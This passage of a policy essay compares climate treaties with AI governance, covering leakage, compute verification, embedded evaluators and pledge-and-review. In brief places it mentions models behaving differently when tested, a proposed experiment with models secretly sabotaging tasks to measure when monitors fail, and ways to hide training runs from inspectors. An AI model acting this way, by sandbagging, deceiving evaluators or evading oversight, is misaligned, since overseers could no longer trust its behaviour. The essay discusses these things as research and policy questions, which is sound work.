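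The students also had to choose just once, with no warning that they were close to the threshold. AI developers can change course as they learn more, as OpenAI did with its partial pause in August 2026. But Barrett and Dannenberg caution that warning signs of a climate tipping point may never appear, be false alarms or come too late. With AI, warning signs could also be missed because a system behaves well when it recognizes that it is being tested.

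In the 2014 experiment, the students played five practice rounds before the real one, so they could fail and try again. People will get some practice with AI from smaller accidents, but if they permanently lost control of a superintelligence, they could not try again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that allows more time to react. Two AI companies choose how fast to advance while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. If either company exceeds that level, a disaster becomes possible but not certain, and the company can pause until safety research catches up. Suppose profits grow by 6% a year if both companies race and by 3% if both keep pace with safety research. Both then prefer going slowly together if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 3%.

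The companies may still race, since each might gain by pulling ahead. In the model, only racing is stable when the risk is low, racing and restraint are both stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. But the companies in the model know exactly where the safe level is and can see each other's progress. If they can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

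### Narrowing the uncertainty about AI

According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks that uncertainty about climate thresholds can never fall close to zero. AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists because they can run experiments on the systems that worry them. For example, they could instruct increasingly capable models to secretly sabotage a task, and measure how often human and AI monitors catch them. If the monitors caught 99% of attempts by one generation of models, 90% by the next and 60% by the one after that, researchers could estimate when monitoring would stop working. They could then publish a prediction for the next model before testing it. Uncertainty about that threshold would shrink if the predictions kept coming true, or if separate teams reached similar estimates by different methods.

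Somebody has to pay for this work, and its results are themselves a public good if published. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models groups whose members can pay to learn an uncertain threshold. Cheap information helps more groups succeed, but expensive information can make them do worse than if nobody could buy any. A member will never pay more for it than contributing would cost, however much the group stands to lose. When buyers share what they learn, groups start cooperating at lower levels of risk. False information does the most damage when it comes from well-connected members. An AI company with a large audience and a commercial interest in people believing the threshold is high could be such a source, which is a reason for governments to fund independent estimates.

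A precise estimate could also be dangerous if it were wrong. In the 2012 experiment, none of the groups that knew both the threshold and the loss contributed more than 159 chips, because they had no reason to go far beyond the threshold of 150. If the true threshold had been 160, all ten groups would have lost. AI developers who trusted a single number might stop just short of it, so evaluators should publish the range of plausible thresholds with their best estimate, and regulators should set limits near the cautious end.

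## Carbon leakage, and whether AI development moves when one country restricts it

A limit on AI will do little good if the work it stops moves abroad. Climate policy has the same problem. Economists call it carbon leakage when one country's cuts cause emissions to rise elsewhere. The leakage rate is that rise as a share of the cuts. If a country cuts 100 tons and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tons as a result, the rate is 20% and global emissions fall by 80 tons. If the rate were above 100%, the cuts would increase global emissions.

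### How much carbon leaks

A carbon price makes European steel more expensive, so some buyers switch to steel from countries without one. Over time, steelmakers may also build their new mills in those countries. Leakage can happen through fuel prices too, because when Europe burns less oil and coal, both get cheaper and other countries burn more. But a carbon price can also lower emissions abroad through technology. If it leads companies to invent a cleaner furnace, mills in countries without a carbon price may buy it as well.

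*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on markets in which companies trade emission permits. Across 25 modelling studies, the estimated leakage rate ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. The rate was about 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions that a policy covered. In one model, adding China to the EU's effort reduced leakage through lost sales from 28% to 3%.

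Studies of what happened after carbon markets opened have mostly found less leakage through trade. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) examined manufacturing in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3% and the average 14%, with higher rates in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

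These low figures may not hold for stricter policies, because the EU gave its most exposed industries free permits for years. Companies also seem more willing to move investments than existing production. Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that firms invested more outside the regulated areas, even in Chinese pilot schemes where carbon cost only about $5 a ton. But some of these studies count new subsidiaries, which are hard to convert into tons of emissions.

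Leakage can also exceed 100%. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 42% for American electricity, where power companies switched from coal to gas, but the total could pass 100% once researchers include the extra coal the United States exported and the growth in world gas production.

### Europe's border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism makes importers pay for the emissions from producing certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertilizer. Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel, the EU carbon price is €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, and the mill has already paid €20 per ton of carbon dioxide at home. Once the charge fully applies, the importer owes 2 × (€80 − €20), or €120 per ton of steel.

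The charge has been in force since January 2026 (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). The EU is phasing it in until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own producers (Frontier Economics, 2026). Norway and Iceland will join in January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*, 2026).

On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products to the EU's carbon border levy from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Most contain a lot of steel or aluminium. Without this change, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by turning steel into machine parts before shipping it to Europe. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that the annual value of the imports covered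 would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. The governments and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally.

The charge also gives other governments a reason to price carbon, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. In November the European Commission set rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad from the charge and explicitly included Turkey's scheme, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026).

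Many developing countries object to the charge. At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, they complained that the draft pact did too little about the harm from one-sided trade measures like this one, and the summit ended without a pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report the complaint in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that largely sides with developing countries. *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* describes two remedies. The EU could charge vulnerable countries less, which would weaken their incentive to cut emissions, or help them pay for cleaner production.

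A border charge also leaves some leakage. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, it lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points. It doesn't stop cheaper oil from raising consumption elsewhere, and a foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest at home.

### Nordhaus's club

Nordhaus's climate club is meant to stop free-riding as well as leakage. Members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, so customs officers don't have to measure the carbon in each product. Nordhaus works through the American decision whether to join when all other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. The figures are yearly gains in billions of dollars.

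| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| **4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Most of the 35.5 comes from tariffs that the United States would impose on the remaining non-members, and this gain would disappear if everyone joined. Even without that gain, joining would be better than staying out (−1.2 versus −8.6).

Nordhaus then modeled whether 15 countries and regions would join at four carbon prices and with tariffs from 0% to 10%. None joined when the tariff was zero.

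| Carbon price | Emission cut if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **$12.50** | 9% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| **$25** | 18% | 3% achieves all the possible gains |
| **$50** | 36% | 5% achieves nearly all of them |
| **$100** | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

Setting a climate club's target carbon price too high can backfire. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target. Most countries would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions enough to meet the higher target, and the tariffs of a club with few members can't do much harm to countries outside it.

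In *Climate Club Futures*, a later version that covers many periods, Nordhaus (2021) finds that tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology are together enough for deep cuts, but neither is enough alone. Better technology makes membership cheaper, so a smaller penalty will get countries to join.

All of this assumes that non-members don't retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. If retaliation is possible, linking trade to a public good leaves countries in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and in an assurance game they may all stay out of the agreement.

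In the experiment, groups of five students played the assurance game. Each student chose whether to contribute to a public good. In the linked version, contributors and non-contributors also lost the gains from trading with each other. Under one rule, any student could impose the link on the whole group. Under the other, the link took effect only if enough students voted for it, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Each cell below covers 20 groups.

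| Gains from trade | One student can impose the link | The link needs enough votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | 19 groups tried it, 15 succeeded | 19 tried it, almost all succeeded |
| **Small** | 20 tried it, fewer than half succeeded | 15 tried it and succeeded |

When the gains from trade were small, a student benefited from contributing only if all four others did too. Groups that failed after one student imposed the link seldom recovered. The voting rule worked better because nobody had to contribute until enough others had committed. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, similarly banned trade with non-members and required a minimum number of members before taking effect.

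### What leakage would mean for AI

For AI, the leakage rate would be the catastrophic risk that a country's rule adds elsewhere, as a share of the risk it removes at home. Suppose a rule stops a project that could cause a catastrophe, and a foreign developer might then build the same system only because the first project was stopped. The leakage rate is the probability that this happens, multiplied by the ratio of the foreign project's risk to the original's.

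| Chance that the project moves | Foreign risk 2% | Foreign risk 5% | Foreign risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **30%** | 30% | 75% | 150% |
| **50%** | 50% | 125% | 250% |

If the foreign developer is as careful as the original one, leakage can't exceed 100%. If the foreign project is five times as risky, the rule increases total risk if the chance of moving exceeds 20%. The same arithmetic applies when steel production moves to a dirtier mill, but mills probably differ less in emissions per ton than AI developers could differ in risk.

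A foreign project counts as leakage only if the rule caused it. If the foreign developer would have built its system anyway, the rule still removes the 2% risk at home and adds none abroad. Opponents of a rule can therefore exaggerate leakage by pointing to any foreign project as evidence that restraint is useless.

Restraint can also reduce risk by delaying development. Suppose the project is certain to move to a developer whose version would carry a 5% risk today, but safety research halves that risk every year. The risk would be 2.5% after a one-year delay and 1.25% after two years, so the rule brings it below the original 2% if it causes a delay of more than about 16 months. Delaying the emission of a ton of carbon dioxide by 16 months achieves very little by comparison, because a large share of it stays in the air for centuries.

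This advantage depends on foreign developers using the safety research. The delay could also let a rival catch up, and a closer race might make both sides less careful.

### How AI work could move

Companies can move AI training more easily than steelmaking in one respect, because they can rent chips abroad and send their data there. That would avoid a rule on American data centres, but not a rule that binds American companies wherever they train. To escape a rule on companies, a company would have to move its headquarters and probably many of its staff and investors. It would also struggle at first to find enough chips elsewhere, because 72% of recently acquired AI computing power is in the United States.

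Customers can switch to foreign AI providers faster than AI companies can move abroad. If strict rules sent a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to China's six leading AI firms, those firms' AI revenue would double. They could spend the extra money on training, but only if they could get the chips.

Chips play much the same role when AI development moves abroad as oil does in carbon leakage. If American developers bought a million fewer chips and the factories kept making as many, the price would fall until someone else bought them. Leakage measured in chips would then be close to 100%, unless the United States also restricted exports.

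Researchers might leave as well, taking knowledge that doesn't appear in any published paper. This has happened in the chip industry, where Liang Mong-song, a former research director at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, went on to help both Samsung and the Chinese company SMIC make more advanced chips. Governments can limit such moves, as the United States did in 2022 when it barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some AI researchers might also prefer to stay and work on safety, especially if they called for the slowdown.

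Openly released models make a national rule harder to enforce, because customers can download a foreign model and run it in their own country. But if the leading developers slowed down, and this left foreign developers with less to copy and slowed them too, leakage would be negative, as it can be when clean technology spreads.

### Evidence from rules so far

European rules have led companies to delay or withhold some AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most EU users in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch. In 2024 Meta withheld its first Llama models that could interpret images from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Neither case shows that training moved anywhere. The disputes were also mostly about personal data, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to limits on dangerous capabilities.

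Companies' threats to leave have so far been poor predictors of what they do. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill could drive engineers out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, and OpenAI remained in San Francisco after a milder law passed in 2025. These cases are weak evidence, because companies have less reason to leave when the final law is mild.

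Data centres seem to move when one country restricts them. Singapore effectively stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022, mainly because of their demand for land and power. Johor, across the border in Malaysia, had around 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021 and more than 1,000 by 2024, counting planned sites. Cheap land and rising demand would have brought some of this to Johor anyway. But the case suggests that a small country can do little by restricting data centres alone when its neighbour welcomes them.

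American chip export controls suggest that a government can limit the spread of the hardware used to train AI, but not stop it. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay within the limits, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train its V3 model. The United States banned the H800 in October 2023, but Chinese companies also smuggled chips and rented computers abroad. Even so, China has acquired only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, probably much less than its companies would have bought without the controls.

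### What an AI club could withhold

A club needs something valuable that it can deny to non-members without much harm to itself. Advanced chips are the strongest candidate. TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, so a few governments could cut off almost any country. The club could also withhold cloud computing, access to its members' best models and, as Aguirre proposes, the right to sell AI in its markets.

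A country can escape Nordhaus's tariff by adopting the club's carbon price, but the United States has not offered to lift its existing chip controls if China adopts AI safety rules, so China gains no chips by adopting them. The United States has relaxed the controls for other reasons. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue.

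If the club offered chips to its members, a country could join, stock up and then leave. The club could rent out computing power instead, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. The threat to withhold chips will weaken as China learns to make better ones, and each year of controls gives it more reason to do so. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and some chip-making equipment.

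Restricting market access has a different weakness. A foreign steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe, and an AI developer could similarly sell a well-tested model in the club while using a more dangerous one internally. To prevent this, the club would have to judge the developer's whole operation as well as the product it sells. A developer with government funding might not need the club's customers.

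Such a club could start by adapting the voting rule from Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could agree on safety rules and penalties that take effect only once all five have ratified them, so that none would lose chip sales or face retaliation alone.

### How to tell whether leakage is large

Before a rule takes effect, researchers would need to record where large training runs, chip purchases, customer spending and AI research jobs are located, and forecast how each would change without the rule. If the regulated country then had 20 fewer large runs than forecast and other countries had 12 more, about 60% of the missing work would have moved abroad. If training in other countries grew no faster than forecast, most of the missing work would probably have stopped.

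Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for some weeks in 2026, which may have produced evidence on how customers respond to a pause. Sales data could show how many customers switched to other developers, which ones they chose and how many came back. If most returned within a month, a developer would probably lose little market share in a short pause. It could lose more in a longer one, because customers would have time to rebuild their software around another model.

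None of this would show whether leakage had passed 100%. Moving 60% of the work would reduce the total danger if the new developers were equally careful, and increase it if their projects were twice as risky. Finding out would require comparing how safely the old and new developers work, which is much harder than counting training runs.

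## Measuring emissions and measuring safety effort

Comparing how safely two developers work is hard partly because safety has no agreed unit. Climate negotiators have the ton of carbon dioxide, and governments have had more than thirty years to learn how to count it.

### How a country counts its emissions

Governments calculate their country's emissions because no instrument can measure the total. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as burning coal, by an emission factor, the average amount of gas released per unit of that activity. A national inventory is a long list of these calculations.

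Suppose a country's power stations burn 10 million tons of hard coal in a year. By the default figures in the IPCC's guidelines, each ton contains 25.8 gigajoules of energy, and each gigajoule releases 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide:

10 million × 25.8 × 94.6 kg = 24.4 million tons of carbon dioxide

If the amount of coal could be wrong by 3% and the emissions per ton of coal by 4%, and the errors are independent, the emissions estimate could be wrong by √(3² + 4²) = 5%, or about 1.2 million tons.

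Other lines are much less certain. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions gave these figures for global emissions in 2019, with other gases converted to equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide.

| | Billion tons | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry** | 38 | ±8% |
| **Carbon dioxide from land use** | 6.6 | ±70% |
| **Methane** | 11 | ±30% |
| **Nitrous oxide** | 2.7 | ±60% |
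| **Fluorinated gases** | 1.4 | ±30% |
| **Total** | 59 | ±11% |

Power companies keep records of the coal they buy, but nobody meters the methane that escapes from faulty valves and cattle. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the American oil and gas industry leaked about 60% more methane than the government's inventory showed. For cattle, the IPCC warns that its simplest emission factors could be wrong by 30% to 50%.

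Estimates of land-use emissions differ partly because of definitions. Many governments attribute all the carbon their managed forests absorb to human action, while global models treat much of it as natural. Giacomo Grassi and colleagues found in 2018 that this and related differences left a gap of about 4 billion tons a year between the two methods. Even coal figures can need large corrections. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17% for some years, and researchers found that its coal released about 40% less carbon per ton than the default emission factors implied.

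Teams of experts review the inventories against common rules. They can ask a government to correct its figures, but under the Paris Agreement they can't punish it. Satellites are good at spotting large methane leaks but less useful for carbon dioxide, because the air already contains so much of it that one country's emissions are hard to pick out. Spotting a leak also doesn't ensure that anyone will fix it. The UN Environment Programme reported in 2024 that only about 1% of its roughly 1,200 satellite alerts had received a substantive response.

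Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions, to some extent, without its government's help. When the United States missed the deadline for its emissions inventory in 2025, they could still use fuel statistics.

### What can be counted in AI

Chips, electricity and computation are all countable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which cloud companies would report each customer's computing twice a year, using a formula much like a line of an emission inventory:

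operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold for extra duties.

But the amount of computation corresponds only to the coal burned. To measure the equivalent of emissions, a regulator would also need to know how much risk each operation adds, which depends on what the developer trained and how carefully. Two developers could use the same amount of computation, but one might stop after an alarming test result while the other continued.

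A country's emissions fall in a recession even if it has no climate policy, so emission inventories don't measure effort. This matters little for the climate, because warming depends on emissions whatever their cause. The corresponding quantity for AI is the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe, so people look for signs of safety effort instead.

Spending is the easiest sign of safety effort to count, but a company could relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Some research is both, since a model that follows instructions better is also easier to sell. A cheap precaution, such as giving one engineer the authority to halt a training run, might also prevent more harm than an expensive laboratory.

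Published safety frameworks describe what a company intends to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some frameworks contain no commitments, and that some companies have fallen short of promises to invest in safety. Even a strict framework doesn't show what managers did when a model came close to one of the framework's limits.

Test scores are closer to what regulators want to know, but they can't certify a model as safe, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the score, and nobody can list in advance every way AI might cause harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that low scores are stronger evidence than high ones. A model that scores low on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that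 respect, but one that scores high may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes results that suggest a model is safe less reassuring.

### Verifying an agreement on computation

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore check how much computation developers use instead of how much effort they put into safety. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says that an ideal agreement might require evidence that each model is safe. It uses limits on training computation as a proxy because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough.

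To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to track new chips, monitor known data centres and find hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider the first two technically feasible. Few companies make the essential parts, and if inspectors doubted what a known data centre was doing, they could have it switched off as a last resort. Finding hidden data centres is the weak point, and it gets harder as the limit gets stricter.

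The proposals they review set limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table below shows how many H100s running at 40% of peak speed would exceed each limit within a year, and how easy a site of that size would be to spot, judging by Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| **10^24** | about 80 | Nothing distinctive, since they fit in a shipping container |
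| **10^25** | about 800 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| **10^26** | about 8,000 | A site slightly smaller than those satellites reliably find |
| **10^27** | about 80,000 | A large cooling plant that would be difficult to hide |

There is little evidence on how well satellites can detect data centres. In its sample, one image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

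*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest limit in the table, so it depends on tracking chips rather than spotting buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, or 5% of the total.

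A 5% error would be respectable in a carbon inventory, and missing 5% of a country's emissions hardly changes the forecast of warming. Undercounting AI chips could matter more, because a million hidden H100s working together could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours.

Inspectors would also need to check that known data centres were doing what their owners declared. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system in which devices on the network record data as it passes. Each side then re-runs samples of the declared work on computers it trusts, and the two compare results. If the results match, inspectors can subtract the confirmed work from everything the chips could have done. The remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run.

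At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. Inspectors would have to account for about 92% of those operations to rule out a hidden training run of 10^25, and more than 99% to rule out one of 10^24. Even then, a developer could spread a forbidden run over several data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent checks, and hope that a cheat who gets past one will be caught by another. The table combines these checks with inspections, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now.

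| Method | What it observes | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspections** | Chips and how their owners use them | Activity between visits | Usable now |
| **Security features in chips** | Traces of what each chip ran | Tampering, including by suppliers | Unsolved technical problems |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | Work disguised as something else | Needs development and testing |
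| **Power meters and re-run samples** | Whether declared work explains the computing used | Programs written to fool the re-run | Needs development and trusted computers |
| **Whistleblowers** | Violations that staff know about | A small, loyal group | Nearly ready |
| **Staff interviews** | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well | Nearly ready |
| **Intelligence agencies** | Secret sites and plans | Unclear | In use for other treaties |

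Forecasts of how long the rest will take depend on how hard governments try. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that countries could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. Scher and Thiergart say most methods need years of research before they can be used, but that inspectors could make up for much of the missing technology if governments let them in.

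Governments may not want to allow inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Inspectors who check a training run might also learn how a laboratory works or which data centres serve the military. Better analysis increases this risk because it extracts more secrets from the same records. A state that fears spying will allow less access, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying.

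The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the Soviet Union, while bound by it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Even where inspections are available, states may hesitate to accuse a powerful country or its ally. AMC Insights (2026) therefore proposes an inspection body that would act automatically on unusual patterns in computing, without waiting for a government to complain.

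### Assessors inside the companies

None of these checks would show whether a developer had ignored a warning from its own staff, though someone inside the company might find out. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

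Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

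OpenAI named four outside assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out of their reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
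- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will give an uncensored report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
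- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The ban on publishing results about internal models seems especially serious, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before customers see it. Apollo Research and Transluce can at least say publicly when a restriction has affected their conclusions.

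The reports will also be hard to compare. Inventory reviewers apply the same rules in every country, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it, and there is no settled way to pay them. Reports on Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore differ because one company was safer or because one let its assessors see more.

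### Shared scientific assessment

Common standards could come from a scientific body. The IPCC, which also summarizes climate research, wrote the rules countries use for their emissions inventories. Governments approve its main summaries line by line. The process is slow, and full assessments come out only every five to eight years, but a government can't easily dismiss a finding it has approved.

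The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, appears more often. The first full edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, and the second about a year later. Its experts write it without line-by-line approval from governments, so they can keep up with the technology better, but governments have less reason to feel bound by its findings. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and are meant to report every year. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026.

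Either body could write counting rules for AI, such as what qualifies as a serious incident, or whether the computation behind an old model counts again when a developer trains a new one from it. But just agreeing on a number would not establish how computation relates to risk. The IPCC's estimate of warming per ton rests on physics and long temperature records, and AI researchers have no similar basis for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

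### Is AI the harder case?

A limit on AI training as high as 10^27 operations would probably be easier to monitor than a national carbon total, which depends on countless boilers, pipelines, cows and forests. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors with access could measure the computation in a declared training run more accurately than anyone can measure a country's methane emissions.

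However, countries currently have little to gain by hiding emissions, since no one penalizes them for emitting too much. A state might hope to gain a lasting military lead from a secret AI project, so it would try much harder to hide it. The limit, like the EU's threshold, could also go out of date while everyone obeyed it. Daley notes that models can gain new abilities from more time to reason, without a new training run.

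The lack of a unit for measuring care matters only if countries agree to continue training AI carefully, in which case AI is much harder to monitor than carbon. If they instead agree to stop training above a certain size, inspectors don't need to measure care. The detection and penalties that Wagman wants are realistic for an agreement to stop, but not for an agreement to be careful, because it has no definition of cheating.

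Governments could test the claim about computation before negotiating a treaty. One team would hide forbidden training runs among the ordinary work of a monitored data centre, a second would try to find them, and a third would record which secrets the second team learned. If the second team caught nearly every run before it finished and learned little else, a limit on computation would be easier to check than most carbon inventories. Scientists did similar joint work on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty, though AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

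To test whether care can be measured, two teams of assessors could rate how careful the same developers are, with equal access and without seeing each other's scores. If their ratings agreed, and the developers they rated highest went on to have fewer serious incidents for the same amount of use, regulators could begin to define a unit of care. If the teams disagreed about which developer was more careful, a treaty that required care would be unenforceable for now.

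## From Kyoto targets to Paris pledges

Climate negotiators have a common unit for measuring emissions, but that doesn't make countries cut them. Since the 1990s governments have tried two kinds of climate treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries bargained over one another's targets and made them legally binding. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

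### Binding targets for a few countries

Kyoto bound 37 countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. Among the rich countries, each concession depended on the others. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, quotes two scholars who say the United States accepted a target of 7% below 1990 levels in these talks, much stronger than it had wanted.

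The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. President Clinton didn't submit it to the Senate, which had already voted against its main terms, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Canada did ratify, with a target of 6% below 1990, but by the end of the 2000s its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 the government announced that it was leaving, and said that buying enough permits to comply would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. The exit took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, and the treaty imposed no penalty for it.

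Kyoto had a formal penalty for missing targets. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons had to make up 130 tons in the next period, and it couldn't sell emission permits in the meantime. But governments negotiated the next period's targets, so a country facing the penalty could hold out for an easy target, refuse to take one, or leave. Harstad notes that Belarus, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine and the United States stayed out of the second period.

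All the countries that stayed in Kyoto for the first period complied. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that only nine of them had emitted more than their targets allowed, and those nine bought permits to cover the difference. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because Russia and Ukraine were far below their limits after their economies collapsed in the 1990s, and the country that would have had to pay the most to comply had left. Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties predicts roughly this pattern, in which the countries that stay in a treaty are the ones that have to do little to comply.

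### Pledges from nearly everyone

Under the Paris Agreement, every government submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge that it writes itself and renews every five years. It also reports on its progress, and experts review the reports. Every five years, governments assess whether their combined efforts are enough to hold warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. Governments are legally required to submit pledges and report on them, but not to achieve them.

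This arrangement is called pledge-and-review. The voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 resemble it, since each company sets its own limits.

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but their first pledges were hard to compare. The United States offered a cut of 26–28% from 2005 levels, and the EU offered 40% from 1990 levels. Russia offered 25–30% from 1990 levels, although its emissions were already about 30% lower than in 1990. Some developing countries promised only to emit less per dollar of output, which lets their total emissions rise as their economies grow.

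### Why a weaker treaty might cut more

The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole called pledge-and-review "completely inadequate" in 2015. Harstad's model gives a reason why governments might choose it anyway, and why it could reduce emissions more than a treaty like Kyoto.

Suppose *n* countries join a treaty and each cuts *x* units more than it would have cut alone. Leaving out constants that don't affect the comparison, each member gains

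(*n* − 1)*x* − *x*²/2

The first term is the benefit from the other members' cuts, and the second is the cost of the member's own cuts. The treaty talks lead each member to choose *x* = *w*(*n* − 1), where *w* is the weight it gives to the welfare of each other member. This weight is close to 1 when countries bargain hard and make every cut conditional on the others, as at Kyoto, and much smaller when each country writes its own pledge.

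Membership places little burden on a country when *w* is small. In the model, a country prefers staying to leaving as long as *n* is no more than 1 + 2/*w*.

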